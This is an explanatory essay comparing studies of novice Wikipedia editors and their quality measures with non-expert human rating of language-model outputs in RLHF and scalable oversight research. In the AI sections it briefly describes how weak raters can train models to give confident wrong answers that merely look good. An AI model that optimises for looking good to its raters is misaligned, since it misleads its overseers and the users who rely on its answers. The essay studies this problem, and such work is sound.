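# What research on Wikipedia's novice editors implies for non-expert oversight of AI outputs

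## How Wikipedia checks its articles and how people check AI outputs

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write, correct and grade. Almost anyone can change almost any article, and the volunteers do most of their checking after a change is public. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (Hill and Shaw, 2020) reports over 6,000 scholarly publications with Wikipedia in the title. Some of this research measures how inexperienced people affect the quality of a shared text and how well they judge that quality.

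Companies that build AI systems pay people to compare and grade the answers of language models (programs that generate text), then use the grades to train and evaluate the models. Like novice Wikipedia editors, many of these people know little about the subjects of the answers they grade. The Wikipedia studies may hold lessons for AI developers if the two jobs are similar in the ways that matter, and judging that requires some knowledge of how each job works.

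### Edits and reverts

In most cases, an edit to a Wikipedia article is visible to every reader as soon as the editor saves it, without anyone approving it first. However, administrators can protect a page so that only certain accounts can edit it, and some wikis use an extension that holds edits back until a reviewer accepts them. An article's revision history keeps every earlier version in order, with the time of each edit and the account that made it, and anyone can compare two versions or restore an old one.

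Wikipedia editors find changes to inspect mainly through two lists. The first shows the latest edits across the site. According to Wikipedia's help page on recent changes, editors use it to correct mistakes and catch vandalism, and they can filter it to show, for example, only the contributions of new editors. The second is the watchlist, a personal list of articles whose changes an editor wants to follow. If an article is on many watchlists, someone who knows it will probably see an edit to it, but an edit to an obscure article may go unseen once it has dropped off the list of recent changes.

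An editor who objects to a change can revert it. Wikipedia's help page defines reverting as undoing the effects of one or more edits, so that all or part of the page returns to an earlier version. Reverts are useful to researchers because the software records millions of them, but many are not judgments that the edit was bad. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), a study of 33,452 newcomers, describes a common case in which a newcomer changes an article, notices a minute later that the change broke the formatting, and undoes it. Wikipedia tags the first edit as reverted, but the tag does not record who reverted it. The study excludes both edits from its measure of quality because no other editor judged them.

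The same study does not simply measure whether a newcomer was ever reverted, because people who edit more have more chances to be reverted. Suppose every edit has a 10% chance of being reverted. A newcomer who makes one edit then has a 10% chance of at least one revert, and a newcomer who makes ten has a 65% chance, though their edits are equally good. Reverts also miss some errors, because a false sentence that nobody notices is not reverted and looks the same in the data as a true one.

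### Quality grades

Editors revert single edits, but they grade whole articles on a scale that runs from Stub through Start, C, B and Good Article to Featured Article. There is also an A-class near the top, which many subject groups skip. Under Wikipedia's content assessment guideline, a Stub is a very basic description, a C-class article is substantial but still lacks important content or has significant problems, and a B-class article is mostly complete without major problems. Any editor can assign grades up to B, even to their own articles. A Good Article generally needs one independent reviewer and a Featured Article needs several. Editors had graded more than seven million articles by November 2022.

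The guideline describes the grades as "somewhat subjective" and the differences between Stub, Start and C as especially so. It does not require graders to know the subject. It describes an A-class article, one of the highest grades, as one in which "a non-expert in the subject would typically find nothing wanting". That is a reasonable target for a general encyclopedia, but it means that a high grade shows that careful readers and people who know Wikipedia's standards were satisfied, not that a specialist has checked the claims.

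### The automatic quality score

Editors regrade articles rarely, so a researcher who wants to know whether an article improved between September and December will seldom find a fresh grade at both dates. A statistical model fills the gap. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, trained it on grades that editors had given, so that it could estimate a grade for any version of any article. The service that supplied these estimates went by the name ORES, and many of the studies of newcomers rely on it. (Wikimedia has been replacing it with a newer service, as the task Wikimedia's *Move Wikidata tools to Lift Wing* records.)

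Li, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Successful Online Socialization*, used the model to compare students who edit for a university course with other newcomers, and they give a worked case. For one version of the article "Communicative planning", the model put the probability of Stub at 0.006, Start at 0.031, C at 0.393, B at 0.182, Good Article at 0.213 and Featured Article at 0.172. To turn six probabilities into one number, Li and colleagues gave Stub the value 1, Start the value 2 and so on up to 6 for Featured Article, multiplied each value by its probability, and added the results:

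0.006 + 0.062 + 1.179 + 0.728 + 1.065 + 1.032 = 4.072

A score of 4.07 is just above B, even though the most likely grade is C. The score is higher because the model also assigns a fair probability to the top two grades. Li and colleagues measured improvement as the change in an article's score from the start of a course to its end.

The sum treats the grades as evenly spaced, which Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Moving from Stub to Start counts as much as moving from Good Article to Featured Article, although the first may take an afternoon and the second has to pass a review by several people. If Featured Article were worth 8 instead of 6, the score for the same version of "Communicative planning" would change to 4.42. A gain of a few tenths of a point therefore does not correspond to a fixed number of hours of work or a fixed benefit to readers, and is safest to use for comparing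 groups of editors whose articles started at similar levels.

A more serious limit is that the model does not assess the writing or the tone. Wikimedia's *ORES* page lists structural features such as the number of sections and references, whether the article has an infobox (the summary panel at the side), and whether the references use the standard template. Wikimedia says that structure correlates strongly with good writing, so the estimates work well in practice. This is plausible, since editors who add references probably look after the prose too. But the correlation reflects how editors have usually worked. If an instructor tells a class to add eight references and three headings to an article, the students can raise the score without improving the prose, so the higher score is weaker evidence that the writing got better.

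The features also don't include whether a claim is true. If someone changes the year of a battle from 1643 to 1463, the article keeps the same sections and references, so its score should not change. A paragraph that misreports the book it cites gets the same credit for the citation as an accurate one. Newer models have the same weakness. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Wikipedia Articles for Content Quality Assessment across Languages* (2024) estimates quality from features such as page length and the number of references and headings relative to length. There is also some risk of circularity, because editors can use a tool that suggests a grade based on the model's prediction, and grades that follow the suggestion may later be used as evidence of what editors think.

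Checking whether articles are accurate takes people who know the subject. In the best-known attempt, in 2005, the journal *Nature* asked experts to identify errors in articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Hill and Shaw recount that the experts found about the same number in each. Error counts don't capture every fault, since an article can be free of mistakes and still leave out half the subject or favor one side of a dispute. Very few studies of newcomers had expert reviewers, and most report reverts or automatic scores.

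### Human ratings of AI outputs

AI developers collect human judgements for two purposes, the first of which is training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the method is used because people can often recognise a good answer but find it very hard to write down a formula for one.

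This works only if raters can reliably recognize the better answer. If they tend to choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn that preference, and training will produce more confident wrong answers. Collecting more ratings from similar people does not help, because they share the same bias. Developers could at least check how often raters agree, but a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* found that most of the major papers on the method report no agreement statistics in their methodology sections.

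The second purpose is evaluation, where people mark a finished model's answers to find out how good the model is. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes a typical task. The study recruited raters online for general competence but did not test their fact-checking skill. They read a sentence from an AI answer, searched the web, and marked the sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not needing a source. Working alone, they were right 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 87.7% for an AI system doing the same task.

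Rating gets harder as models improve, though not at a steady rate. A non-expert rater comparing two summaries of a short story can read the story, but the same rater comparing two proofs in number theory has little to judge except layout, length and tone. The rater will still pick one, and the choice will be recorded like any other. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the danger as rewarding behaviour that "looks good" without being good, and adds that raters work under time pressure while outputs grow longer and more complex.

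Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers well before any single piece is too difficult for an expert to understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

Research on these problems is called scalable oversight. It develops methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat. Bodkin and colleagues trace it to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, who were concerned with making good use of limited human attention. They contrast this with a 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and others, which is about supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the relevant skills. *Calibrating Conservatism for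 Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the later definition. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also suggest merely covering more outputs.

Some proposals split a hard task into parts that people can check, then combine their verdicts into a judgement of the whole. Others use debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether these methods work for loosely defined research tasks. Bodkin and colleagues find no documented case of a leading developer using them in production.

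### Process expertise and subject expertise

"Novice" means different things in the two literatures. A Wikipedia newcomer has made few or no edits, but may be a professor. Newcomers lack process expertise, which is a grasp of the rules, tools and standards of the work. According to Li and colleagues, they have to learn, among other things, which content is appropriate, how to write from a neutral point of view, which sources count as trustworthy and how to format citations. Subject expertise is knowing a field well enough to judge claims about it. Wikipedia's page on assessing articles describes a hypothetical professor who writes the definitive article on a subject and sees "no need to add citations".

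Suppose a physician makes her first Wikipedia edit to an article on a disease she treats. She corrects an outdated dosage from memory and cites no source. Another editor sees an unsourced change to medical information from an unknown account and reverts it. The revert follows Wikipedia's rules but makes the article less accurate. A researcher will record only that a newcomer's edit was rejected, although the physician could have avoided the revert by spending half an hour learning the sourcing rules.

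A veteran copy-editor working on a physics article is in the opposite position. He can spot a missing citation or a loaded phrase, and he can check a quotation against its source. But he may replace "velocity" with "speed" to avoid repeating a word, without knowing that in physics velocity has a direction and speed does not. A tutorial on Wikipedia's rules would not have prevented this mistake. Few other editors will check the edit, because it reads well and comes from a trusted account.

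A trained AI rater reading a legal memo mostly resembles the copy-editor. She knows her guidelines well and can tell whether the memo answers the question and keeps to the requested format, but not whether it interprets a precedent correctly. She can, however, look up whether a cited case exists, and with some instruction she could learn to check whether a later court overruled it. These are checkable claims, which a person without subject expertise can test with reasonable effort, and for them process expertise can partly substitute for legal training. How much a non-expert rater can achieve therefore depends partly on how much of an output consists of such claims.

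Research on Wikipedia's newcomers mainly concerns people who lack process expertise, while the worry about AI raters is mainly that they lack subject expertise. A finding that training helps newcomers therefore may not apply to AI raters.

### Writing, reviewing and rating

The kind of task also matters. Writing means producing or changing text, as the physician did. Reviewing means examining someone else's text and acting on particular faults by reverting, correcting or commenting. Rating means giving a whole text a score, or choosing between two texts, without changing them. The same person may do all three on Wikipedia, but they require different skills. A writer can stick to what she knows, while a reviewer has to notice someone else's errors, possibly in a part of the subject she has never thought about. A rater has to weigh all of a text's strengths and faults to reach a single verdict.

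AI oversight, as developers mostly practise it, is most similar to rating. For example, people pick the better of two answers or mark a sentence accurate or inaccurate. Reviewing is the next most similar, as when engineers inspect code that a model has written. Writing is the least similar, but most of the research on Wikipedia's newcomers and student editors is about writing.

Hill and Shaw, after more than a decade of surveying this research, concluded that scholars still know little about when lessons from Wikipedia's organisation apply elsewhere. How well do inexperienced people write, review and rate on Wikipedia, and under what conditions do they do better? How far can the answers guide the oversight of AI systems, where raters may know the rules thoroughly but know very little about the subject?

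## How good newcomers' edits are

Most people who edit Wikipedia for the first time are trying to improve it, and many succeed. The best evidence comes from studies in which experienced editors graded newcomers' edits by hand. Other researchers used much larger datasets and measures that took less work, and some reached more negative conclusions. Most of these results are compatible with the hand-graded ones because the researchers were measuring different things.

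### First edits graded by hand

In April 2011, Wikimedia Foundation staff randomly sampled 155 people who had just registered on the English Wikipedia and made at least one edit, and graded each person's first edit from 1 to 5. According to the technology news site Softpedia, a 1 meant pure vandalism and a 5 meant a sizeable, sourced addition that could have come from a very experienced editor. The staff judged that 23.2% of the edits were in bad faith and another 19.4% were well meant but fell below Wikipedia's standards. The rest, somewhat more than half, could stay as they were.

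The sample is small, so if 57% of its edits were acceptable, the true share among that month's newcomers could plausibly be from 49% to 65%. The Foundation compared it with a similar sample from 2004. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2011), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that vandalism had multiplied since 2004 while the share of acceptable edits had slipped. One reader doubted that the changes were significant and asked what makes a single edit "excellent" rather than "average".

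Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, used a larger sample and simpler categories. They wanted to know why the number of active editors had been falling since 2007. One possibility was that newcomers had got worse, in which case editors were right to reject more of their work. To test this, they sampled 100 newcomers from every half-year between 2001 and 2011, about 2,100 people in all, and looked at each person's first editing session, meaning all the edits the person made without a break of an hour or more. The average session had 3.67 edits, according to Meta-Wiki's *Research:Newcomer quality*, the project's public record. Five experienced Wikipedians read the sessions with the dates hidden and put each newcomer into one of four categories:

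- vandals, who posted slurs, libel or blatant spam;
- bad-faith editors, who added jokes or nonsense but meant no serious harm;
- good-faith editors, who were trying to help but not succeeding, for example by adding their opinions;
- "golden" editors, who were already making valuable contributions.

As a check, all five raters graded the same 100 newcomers. They agreed less than the researchers had expected, with a Kendall's W of 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). When the researchers merged the categories into desirable (golden and good faith) and undesirable, 93.6% of the ratings agreed with the group. Some of that increase is automatic, because fewer categories leave less room to disagree. But the researchers also concluded, on Meta-Wiki, that experienced editors generally agree about what a newcomer intended and often disagree about whether the newcomer improved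 the encyclopedia. These raters knew Wikipedia's rules very well, so expertise in the process alone was not enough to make them agree about quality.

The share of desirable newcomers fell from 92.2% in the first half of 2005 to 79.8% in the first half of 2006, then stayed roughly level. (The figures on Meta-Wiki imply a smaller fall, from 85.5% to 82.9%, with the same levelling off.) The share of golden newcomers fell more, from 61.2% to 40.9%. In a Wikimedia Foundation blog post, Halfaker summed up the findings by saying that about 80% of newcomers were not out to do obvious harm, and about 40% made valuable contributions in their first session.

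Rejections of newcomers' edits rose even though the quality of those edits had stopped falling. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers with at least one reverted edit in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. Among well-meaning but unsuccessful newcomers, the share who had an edit reverted or deleted rose from 15.7% to 48.6% between 2005 and 2006. The Signpost reported in May 2011 that the Foundation had sampled several hundred messages to new users and found that praise had declined over the years while template warnings had increased.

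This does not prove that editors had become unfair. Halfaker and colleagues cite an analysis which found that newcomers in 2009 edited articles four times as long as those newcomers edited in 2004, and that edits to longer articles were more likely to be rejected. A sentence that would be useful in a three-line stub may repeat something or break up an argument in a long article. Standards had also risen, since Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged editors in 2006 to put quality ahead of quantity. The five raters didn't know the dates, so they could not adjust for what editors expected at the time. Still, after reading the edits, the researchers had the impression that most rejections of desirable newcomers came from misunderstandings about the community's norms. If so, these newcomers mainly lacked process expertise.

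### Novices' edits and article grades

Grading individual edits by hand doesn't show what happens to an article as edits accumulate. Gorbatai studied this in a 2012 Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Social Structure and Mechanisms of Collective Production*. From a dataset of about 187 million edits to more than 3.5 million articles, made between January 2001 and May 2009, Gorbatai analysed a random one percent of the articles, or 21,986. A novice was anyone with fewer than 100 edits, including people without an account. Gorbatai calls everyone else an expert, but means expertise in the process of editing Wikipedia, so "experienced editors" is a better name.

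Gorbatai used a logistic regression to estimate how an article's chance of having a grade of B or better varied with the cumulative edits made by experienced editors and by novices. In the simplest model, articles with more edits by experienced editors were more likely to have such a grade (coefficient 1.673), while articles with more edits by novices were less likely to (coefficient −0.321).

To see how large these effects are, consider what happens when the number of edits doubles. Gorbatai entered both counts as logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, doubling a count adds 0.693 to its logarithm, and the odds change by the following factors:

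- experienced editors: e^(1.673 × 0.693) ≈ 3.2
- novices: e^(−0.321 × 0.693) ≈ 0.8

Under the model, an article with a 5% chance of being B-class or better would have a 14% chance if it had twice as many edits from experienced editors, and a 4% chance if it had twice as many from novices. If it had twice as many from both groups, its odds would still be about two and a half times as high.

The negative coefficient comes from comparing articles that had the same number of edits from experienced editors, so novices did a larger share of the work on the articles with more novice edits. The comparison doesn't show that an article would be better if Wikipedia kept novices out. Novices also added material. Doubling their edits was associated with an article about 10% longer, compared with 33% for doubling experienced editors' edits.

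Novices' edits may not have caused the lower grades. Gorbatai had only one grade for each article, from May 2010, and so could not see whether grades fell after novices arrived. Experienced editors who want an article to reach Good Article status will also make dozens of edits to get it there, so their goal may explain both the edits and the high grade.

Another problem is that experienced editors assign the grades, using standards of sourcing and layout that other experienced editors know and most novices don't. This is not exactly bias, since the standards are generally good. But part of the difference between the two coefficients may reflect conformity to Wikipedia's conventions rather than greater usefulness or accuracy for readers.

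Popular subjects also attract novices. An article about a television series may get hundreds of casual edits, and experienced editors may spend most of their own edits cleaning up after vandals, so both counts will be high even though the article has improved little. Gorbatai tried to allow for this by holding page views constant in every model. The fullest model also controlled for reverts, page protection, article length and subject category, among other things. In that model the coefficients shrank to 1.321 for experienced editors and −0.223 for novices, so doubling the edits multiplies the odds by about 2.5 and 0.86 respectively. The novice coefficient lost almost a third of its size, and differences that Gorbatai could not measure might reduce it further. Experienced editors probably do raise grades, because they know how to supply the citations and sensible structure that a B-class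 article needs. The evidence that novices lower grades is much weaker.

### Novices as a signal to experienced editors

Gorbatai was mainly interested in how volunteers find out what readers want. A shopkeeper can look at sales, but Wikipedia's editors at the time could not see how many people viewed an article. Gorbatai proposed that novices unintentionally show editors what readers want. A reader finds a poor article and tries to fix it, and an experienced editor notices the attempt and improves the article properly.

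Interviews with 35 experienced editors supported this idea. One said that when he logged on to find hundreds of changes to the articles on his watchlist, he first checked those by occasional editors, because many of those editors did not add good content. Another was pleased when strangers corrected his typos, because it showed that people were reading closely. Gorbatai also approached 50 novices, but none gave an interview.

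Gorbatai also tested the idea statistically, using half-month periods from October 2008 to January 2009. When an article had more novice edits in one period, it tended to have more edits by experienced editors in the next. Gorbatai compared consecutive periods because experienced editors often revert a novice straight away, and those reverts would otherwise look like extra interest in the article. In models that compared each article only with itself over time, doubling the novice edits went with about 4% more edits by experienced editors in the following period. In models that also compared different articles with each other, the figure was 14% to 18%.

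The 4% figure is more trustworthy because lasting differences between articles, such as how famous the subject is, can't explain it, though events still might. If a politician resigns, novices and experienced editors may both work on the article for weeks without either group responding to the other. Gorbatai found the same pattern in articles without sudden spikes in page views, which makes this explanation less likely, though interest can also build gradually. The analysis also counts experienced editors' later edits without measuring how much they improved the article. In a later version of the paper, *The Paradox of Novice Contributions to Collective Production* (2014), Gorbatai concludes that novices lower quality directly but also motivate experienced editors to raise it.

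In a randomised experiment, Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues (2021) added content to some Wikipedia pages, left similar pages unchanged, and compared the two groups over four years. The pages with new content got more edits in the first two years, but most of those edits only modified the added text. The researchers could rule out an effect of more than 12% on the growth in length over the four years. These results are a reason to be cautious about claims that newcomers' edits set off broad improvements. They don't test Gorbatai's theory directly, because a novice's clumsy correction may signal that an article needs work in a way that a good new paragraph does not.

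### People who contribute once and leave

Anthony, Smith and Williamson (2007), in *The Quality of Open Source Production*, reached a more flattering conclusion about casual contributors. They sampled 7,058 contributors to the French and Dutch Wikipedias and calculated how much of each person's text was still in the articles in March 2005. The average retention rates were:

| | 1–4 edits | 5 or more edits |
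|---|---|---|
| Unregistered contributors | 75% | 69% |
| Registered contributors | 67% | 73% |

Anthony and colleagues call the people in the top left cell Good Samaritans and say their contributions are the highest in quality. They suggest that some were specialists who cared about one topic and had no interest in joining a community, such as a physician who corrects a dosage and never comes back. This is plausible, but they had no data on what the contributors knew. The Good Samaritans' lead over committed registered editors, 75% to 73%, is also small enough to be due to chance.

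The retention measure favours small edits to finished articles. Anthony and colleagues took the version of the article that a contributor saved, counted how many of its characters were still there in March 2005, and divided by the article's length at that date. The count includes text the contributor didn't change, on the grounds that leaving it alone implies accepting it. If one person fixes a comma in an 8,000-character article that nobody touches again, that person's retention rate is close to 100%. If another person adds 1,500 characters to a 500-character stub, and later editors expand it to 8,000 characters without deleting anything, that person's rate is only 25%, although the second contribution was far more valuable.

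Because small edits survive more easily, Anthony and colleagues adjusted for the size of the edit and the article. Among people with fewer than five edits, text from unregistered contributors still survived better than text from registered ones. But all the factors in their main models together explained only 7% to 8% of the variation in retention, so whether someone has an account is a very weak predictor of how long their text will last.

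### First-time, unregistered and Tor editors

*Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (Tran, Hill and colleagues, 2019) judged edits both by whether they were reverted and by hand-grading, so the two measures can be compared. It studied edits made through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. Wikipedia blocks editing through Tor, but the researchers found 11,363 edits that got through between 2007 and 2018. They compared these with edits from the same months by three groups: people without an account, people making the first edit from a new account, and people whose accounts had earlier edits.

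Four coders then judged a sample of about 3,300 edits without knowing who had made them. They called an edit damaging if they would want to remove it, for example because it was wrong, sloppy or against Wikipedia's style.

| Group | Revert rate | Judged damaging by coders |
|---|---|---|
| Tor users | 41.1% | 29.9% |
| Other unregistered editors | 30.3% | 27.9% |
| First edit from an account | 35.2% | 35.4% |
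| Accounts with earlier edits | 5.5% | 7.3% |

For three of the groups, the two columns are close. Wikipedia's editors, who could see the account name, reverted first-time editors' edits about as often as blind coders found fault with them. This suggests that the high revert rate for newcomers is not simply due to prejudice, at least on average. But the totals could match even if editors and coders objected to different edits, so Wikipedia's editors may have reverted some good edits and kept some bad ones.

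Tor users are the exception, with a revert rate 11 points above the coders' figure. Much of the excess came from arguments, in which Tor users often reverted other people and fewer than a third of those reverts lasted. Excluding reverts, 63.8% of Tor users' edits stood, almost the same as the 64.7% for first-time editors. Suspicion probably contributed too, since a few of the editors who reverted Tor users gave reasons such as "proxy" or "sock" (a second account used deceptively).

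Tran and colleagues also measured how much added text survived the next seven revisions. First-time editors averaged 456 surviving words or pieces of markup per edit, compared with 282 for unregistered editors and 836 for established accounts. A few very large contributions heavily influence these averages. In most years, ten or fewer words or pieces of markup survived from a newcomer's typical edit, partly because many edits only delete or correct something.

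As a last check, the researchers used an ORES model that scores single edits, unlike the one that estimates article grades, and set it to treat every edit as coming from a brand-new account. Established editors still scored best, so the model was responding to something in the edits themselves. But it was fairly inaccurate on newcomers' edits. Given one damaging and one harmless edit by first-time editors, it would rank them in the same order as the human coders only about 70% of the time, which is a lot of noise for a study that relies on automatic scores.

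### Citations

*Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) measured how well newcomers add sources, one of the first things Wikipedia expects them to learn. One score was the share of sentences in an article that lacked a citation, among those that a machine-learning model judged to need one. The other was the share of citations that pointed to websites Wikipedia has deprecated or blacklisted. Novices were editors in the bottom quarter by number of previous edits, and experienced editors were those in the top quarter. The researchers matched the two groups' edits on size, topic and the article's earlier score, to avoid comparing a typo fix with a new section.

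In a random sample of articles, the average edit by an experienced editor lowered the share of uncited sentences by 1.3 percentage points, while the average edit by a novice raised it by 1.6 points. On the most-viewed articles, the average experienced editor's edit lowered it by 0.7 points and the average novice's edit raised it by 0.2. These differences are statistically significant, but the dataset was so large that almost any difference would be. In an article with 50 sentences that need citations, a rise of 1.6 points amounts to less than one more uncited sentence.

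The results for unreliable sources were smaller still, and inconsistent. On the most-viewed articles, experienced editors did very slightly better. In the random sample, novices' edits lowered the share of unreliable sources by 0.3 points and experienced editors' by 0.1. This does not fit the paper's general conclusion that experienced editors are better at avoiding them.

Baigutanova and colleagues also found that novices did better if they had ever edited an article on the same day as an experienced editor. In the random sample, these novices' edits raised the share of uncited sentences by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for other novices. They may have learned by watching, but people who choose busy, well-kept articles are also more likely to edit on the same day as an experienced editor, and matching on topic and number of earlier edits removes only some of that difference.

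### Why the results differ

The same edit can rate well on one study's measure and badly on another's. Suppose a newcomer adds a true paragraph about a 1953 flood to an article on a small town, without citing a source. Halfaker and colleagues' raters would agree that the edit was in good faith, but might disagree about whether it was "golden". Tran and colleagues' coders would probably accept it. On Baigutanova and colleagues' measure, it would make the article worse, because it adds sentences that need a citation. If nobody changed the article afterwards, the edit would get the highest possible score for retention, but if another editor removed it for lack of a source, it would count as reverted. The article would remain Start-class, so Gorbatai's data would show the edit as another novice contribution to a low-graded article.

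These findings are compatible. Most newcomers can mean well, and most of their edits can be worth keeping, even though articles that depend heavily on newcomers have lower grades. A high grade requires planning, restructuring and thorough sourcing, which a series of harmless small edits doesn't provide.

The studies also define their groups differently, which is one reason not to average their percentages. Someone with 60 edits is a novice in Gorbatai's study but belongs with the established accounts in Tran and colleagues' comparison. Halfaker and colleagues classified people by a whole session, whereas Tran and colleagues classified single edits, so a person who made one good edit and one bad one could fall into both categories in Tran and colleagues' study but only one in Halfaker and colleagues'.

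Few of these measures would detect a false claim. Tran and colleagues' coders had to spot misinformation without looking anything up, so they would probably have missed a newcomer writing 1935 instead of 1953. Nobody recorded what the newcomers knew about the topics they edited, so their poorer results are not evidence about people who lack subject expertise.

It is also unclear how much of the gap between newcomers and experienced editors is due to learning. Of the edits from established accounts, 92.7% were harmless, compared with 64.6% of first edits from new ones. Some established editors presumably improved with practice. But vandals tend to get blocked, and people who are bad at editing may lose interest, so established editors would look better than newcomers even if nobody learned anything. To tell how much is due to learning, researchers need to follow the same people over time,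 or train some newcomers and not others.

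## Student editors and the effect of training

University courses come close to a test of training. Since 2010, instructors have asked students to write or expand Wikipedia articles as coursework, with tutorials, a timetable and a grade. Students' articles improve more than other newcomers' articles, but none of the main studies assigned people to a course at random, so the difference mixes the effect of training with the effects of the grade, the supervision and the kind of person who goes to university. Trials that offered training or advice to ordinary newcomers give some idea of how much of the difference training could explain.

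### How a course works

Wiki Education, a non-profit organisation, runs the programme in the United States and Canada and supported almost 6,000 students in autumn 2021. Ramjohn (2022), a member of its staff, describes the procedure in *Why student editors are good for Wikipedia*. An instructor plans the assignment with an online tool, and someone at Wiki Education approves the plan. Students complete training modules and exercises, then choose an article, preferably a Stub or a Start. They collect sources, write a draft on a practice page, review one another's drafts and move their text into the live article.

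Software emails the instructor when students fall behind on the training, and it alerts staff when a student edits a Good or Featured Article or adds text that may violate copyright. An ordinary newcomer gets only a welcome message with links to help pages.

### Quality scores from 770 classes

Li and colleagues made the largest comparison. They took 16,819 students from 770 classes and an equal number of ordinary accounts, each registered within five days of a student's. The classes ran in 2015 and 2016, well before students could ask a language model to write their articles. Li and colleagues computed the automatic quality score of each article at the start and end of the term:

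| Who edited the article | Start | End | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary newcomers | 3.33 | 3.38 | 0.05 |
| All students | 3.20 | 3.45 | 0.25 |
| Students with individual assignments | 3.20 | 3.44 | 0.24 |
| Students with group assignments | 3.19 | 3.48 | 0.29 |

A gain of 0.25 is a quarter of the distance between two neighbouring grades, such as C and B. It is five times the ordinary newcomers' gain, but that ratio exaggerates the difference between the two groups of people. The students edited 16,894 articles, or about one each. Only 22% of the ordinary accounts edited any articles, but those accounts edited 29,022, or seven or eight each. Someone who spends a term rewriting one article should raise its score more than someone who fixes a typo in each of eight. The scores also include changes that other editors made to the articles during the term.

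The other 78% of the control accounts never edited an article. Some of their owners probably never meant to, since Wikipedia automatically creates an English account when a logged-in user of another language edition visits the English one. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only accounts that had edited at least once. The students' lead in the number of edits shrank from 14 times as many to about 5 times as many. Their lead in quality hardly changed, going from 0.207 to 0.215 points, as expected, because an account that edits nothing adds no articles to the quality comparison.

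Grading could also explain the students' results. To see what happened without it, Li and colleagues followed the students after their courses ended and compared them with people who had just registered. The former students made about three times as many edits as the new users, and 4.2% of them were still editing a year later, compared with 2.1% of the new users. Either the experience had some lasting effect, or the courses reached people who were more inclined to edit. But this part of the study counted edits without scoring the articles, so it doesn't show how well students write when nobody is grading them.

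How much an article can improve also depends on its topic. The two groups' articles started at similar scores, so the students did not simply have weaker articles to work on. But a short article on a topic in sociology or geology may have plenty of published research to draw on, which students can get through a university library. An article of the same quality about a local band may already cite everything written on the subject.

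The score also favours the sort of work the courses teach. The model counts references and headings, and the training modules cover how to cite sources. Ramjohn cites a study that found students in the programme made up 15.5% of the editors who added scholarly citations to English Wikipedia in 2016.

### Group work and messages

Students who shared an article with classmates raised its score by 0.05 points more than students who worked alone. Li and colleagues suggest that groups planned better, read more and criticised one another's drafts. A simpler explanation is that two or three people put more hours into the article than one person did, in which case 0.05 points is a small gain for the extra work.

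Li and colleagues also counted the messages on students' Wikipedia talk pages, where editors write to one another. Only messages from fellow students were associated with higher article quality, and the association was tiny, with nearly three times as many messages corresponding to a score 0.013 points higher. Messages from everyone else, including experienced editors, were associated with more editing but not with better articles.

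This is weak evidence that advice from experienced editors is useless. Editors may write most often to students whose work has problems, which would hide any benefit. The count also combines very different kinds of messages. Li and colleagues read 331 messages to and from 40 students and found that Wiki Education's staff usually explained what to do next, whereas other experienced editors often just announced a deletion or objected to a phrase. Much of the help students gave each other happened in classrooms, where the researchers couldn't count it.

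### Human assessment and lasting text

Human reviewers also found improvement. The Wikimedia Foundation had them assess 124 articles from spring 2012 classes, and 109 (88%) had improved. Articles that existed before the course rose from an average of 11.26 to 14.20 on a 26-point scale, a gain of about 11% of the scale. Li and colleagues' 0.25 points is 5% of the distance from Stub to Featured Article. The two scales measure different things, but both results suggest that a typical student makes a poor or middling article somewhat better. The 2012 figures cover only students' articles, so they don't show how much ordinary editing would have improved them over a term.

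The Foundation also measured how much of the students' text lasted. According to the education-technology blog Hack Education, the average student added 1,855 bytes that stayed on Wikipedia (perhaps 300 words), compared with 491 bytes (perhaps 80 words) for a random selection of new users who joined at about the same time. About half of the students added at least 1,000 bytes that were still there six months later, while more than half of the other new users added nothing that lasted.

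These results can't show how much work the students created for other editors. Suppose a student adds 2,000 words and an experienced editor spends an evening repairing the citations and reordering paragraphs. Most of the text survives and the score rises, so the student gets credit for work that two people did. If the editor would otherwise have improved a different article, the benefit to Wikipedia is smaller than either measure suggests.

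### Students and psychologists

*Wikipedia Classroom Experiment* (Farzan and Kraut, 2013) compared students with people who had far more subject expertise. In 2011 the Association for Psychological Science had begun urging its members to improve Wikipedia's psychology articles by editing the articles themselves or having their classes do it. The study covered 640 students in 36 of these classes, who edited 840 articles and added 442,218 words, about as many as in a 1,200-page textbook.

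Farzan and Kraut measured quality by the percentage of added words that were still in the article in June 2012. It was 67% for students, 66% for psychologists with PhDs who edited on their own, and about 55% for other new editors of articles on psychology, sociology and neuroscience. The students, who were graded, also added 3.4 times as many words as the psychologists, who were not.

Farzan and Kraut found that other editors deleted about the same share of the students' text as of the experts', and concluded that the two were indistinguishable in quality. But most of those editors were not psychologists and would have deleted text for missing citations or bad style more readily than for a subtle mistake about memory or personality. A psychologist's paragraph could therefore be much more accurate than a student's without being any more likely to survive. Editors had also had at most a few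 months to delete some of the students' text by June 2012, because some of the classes ran that spring.

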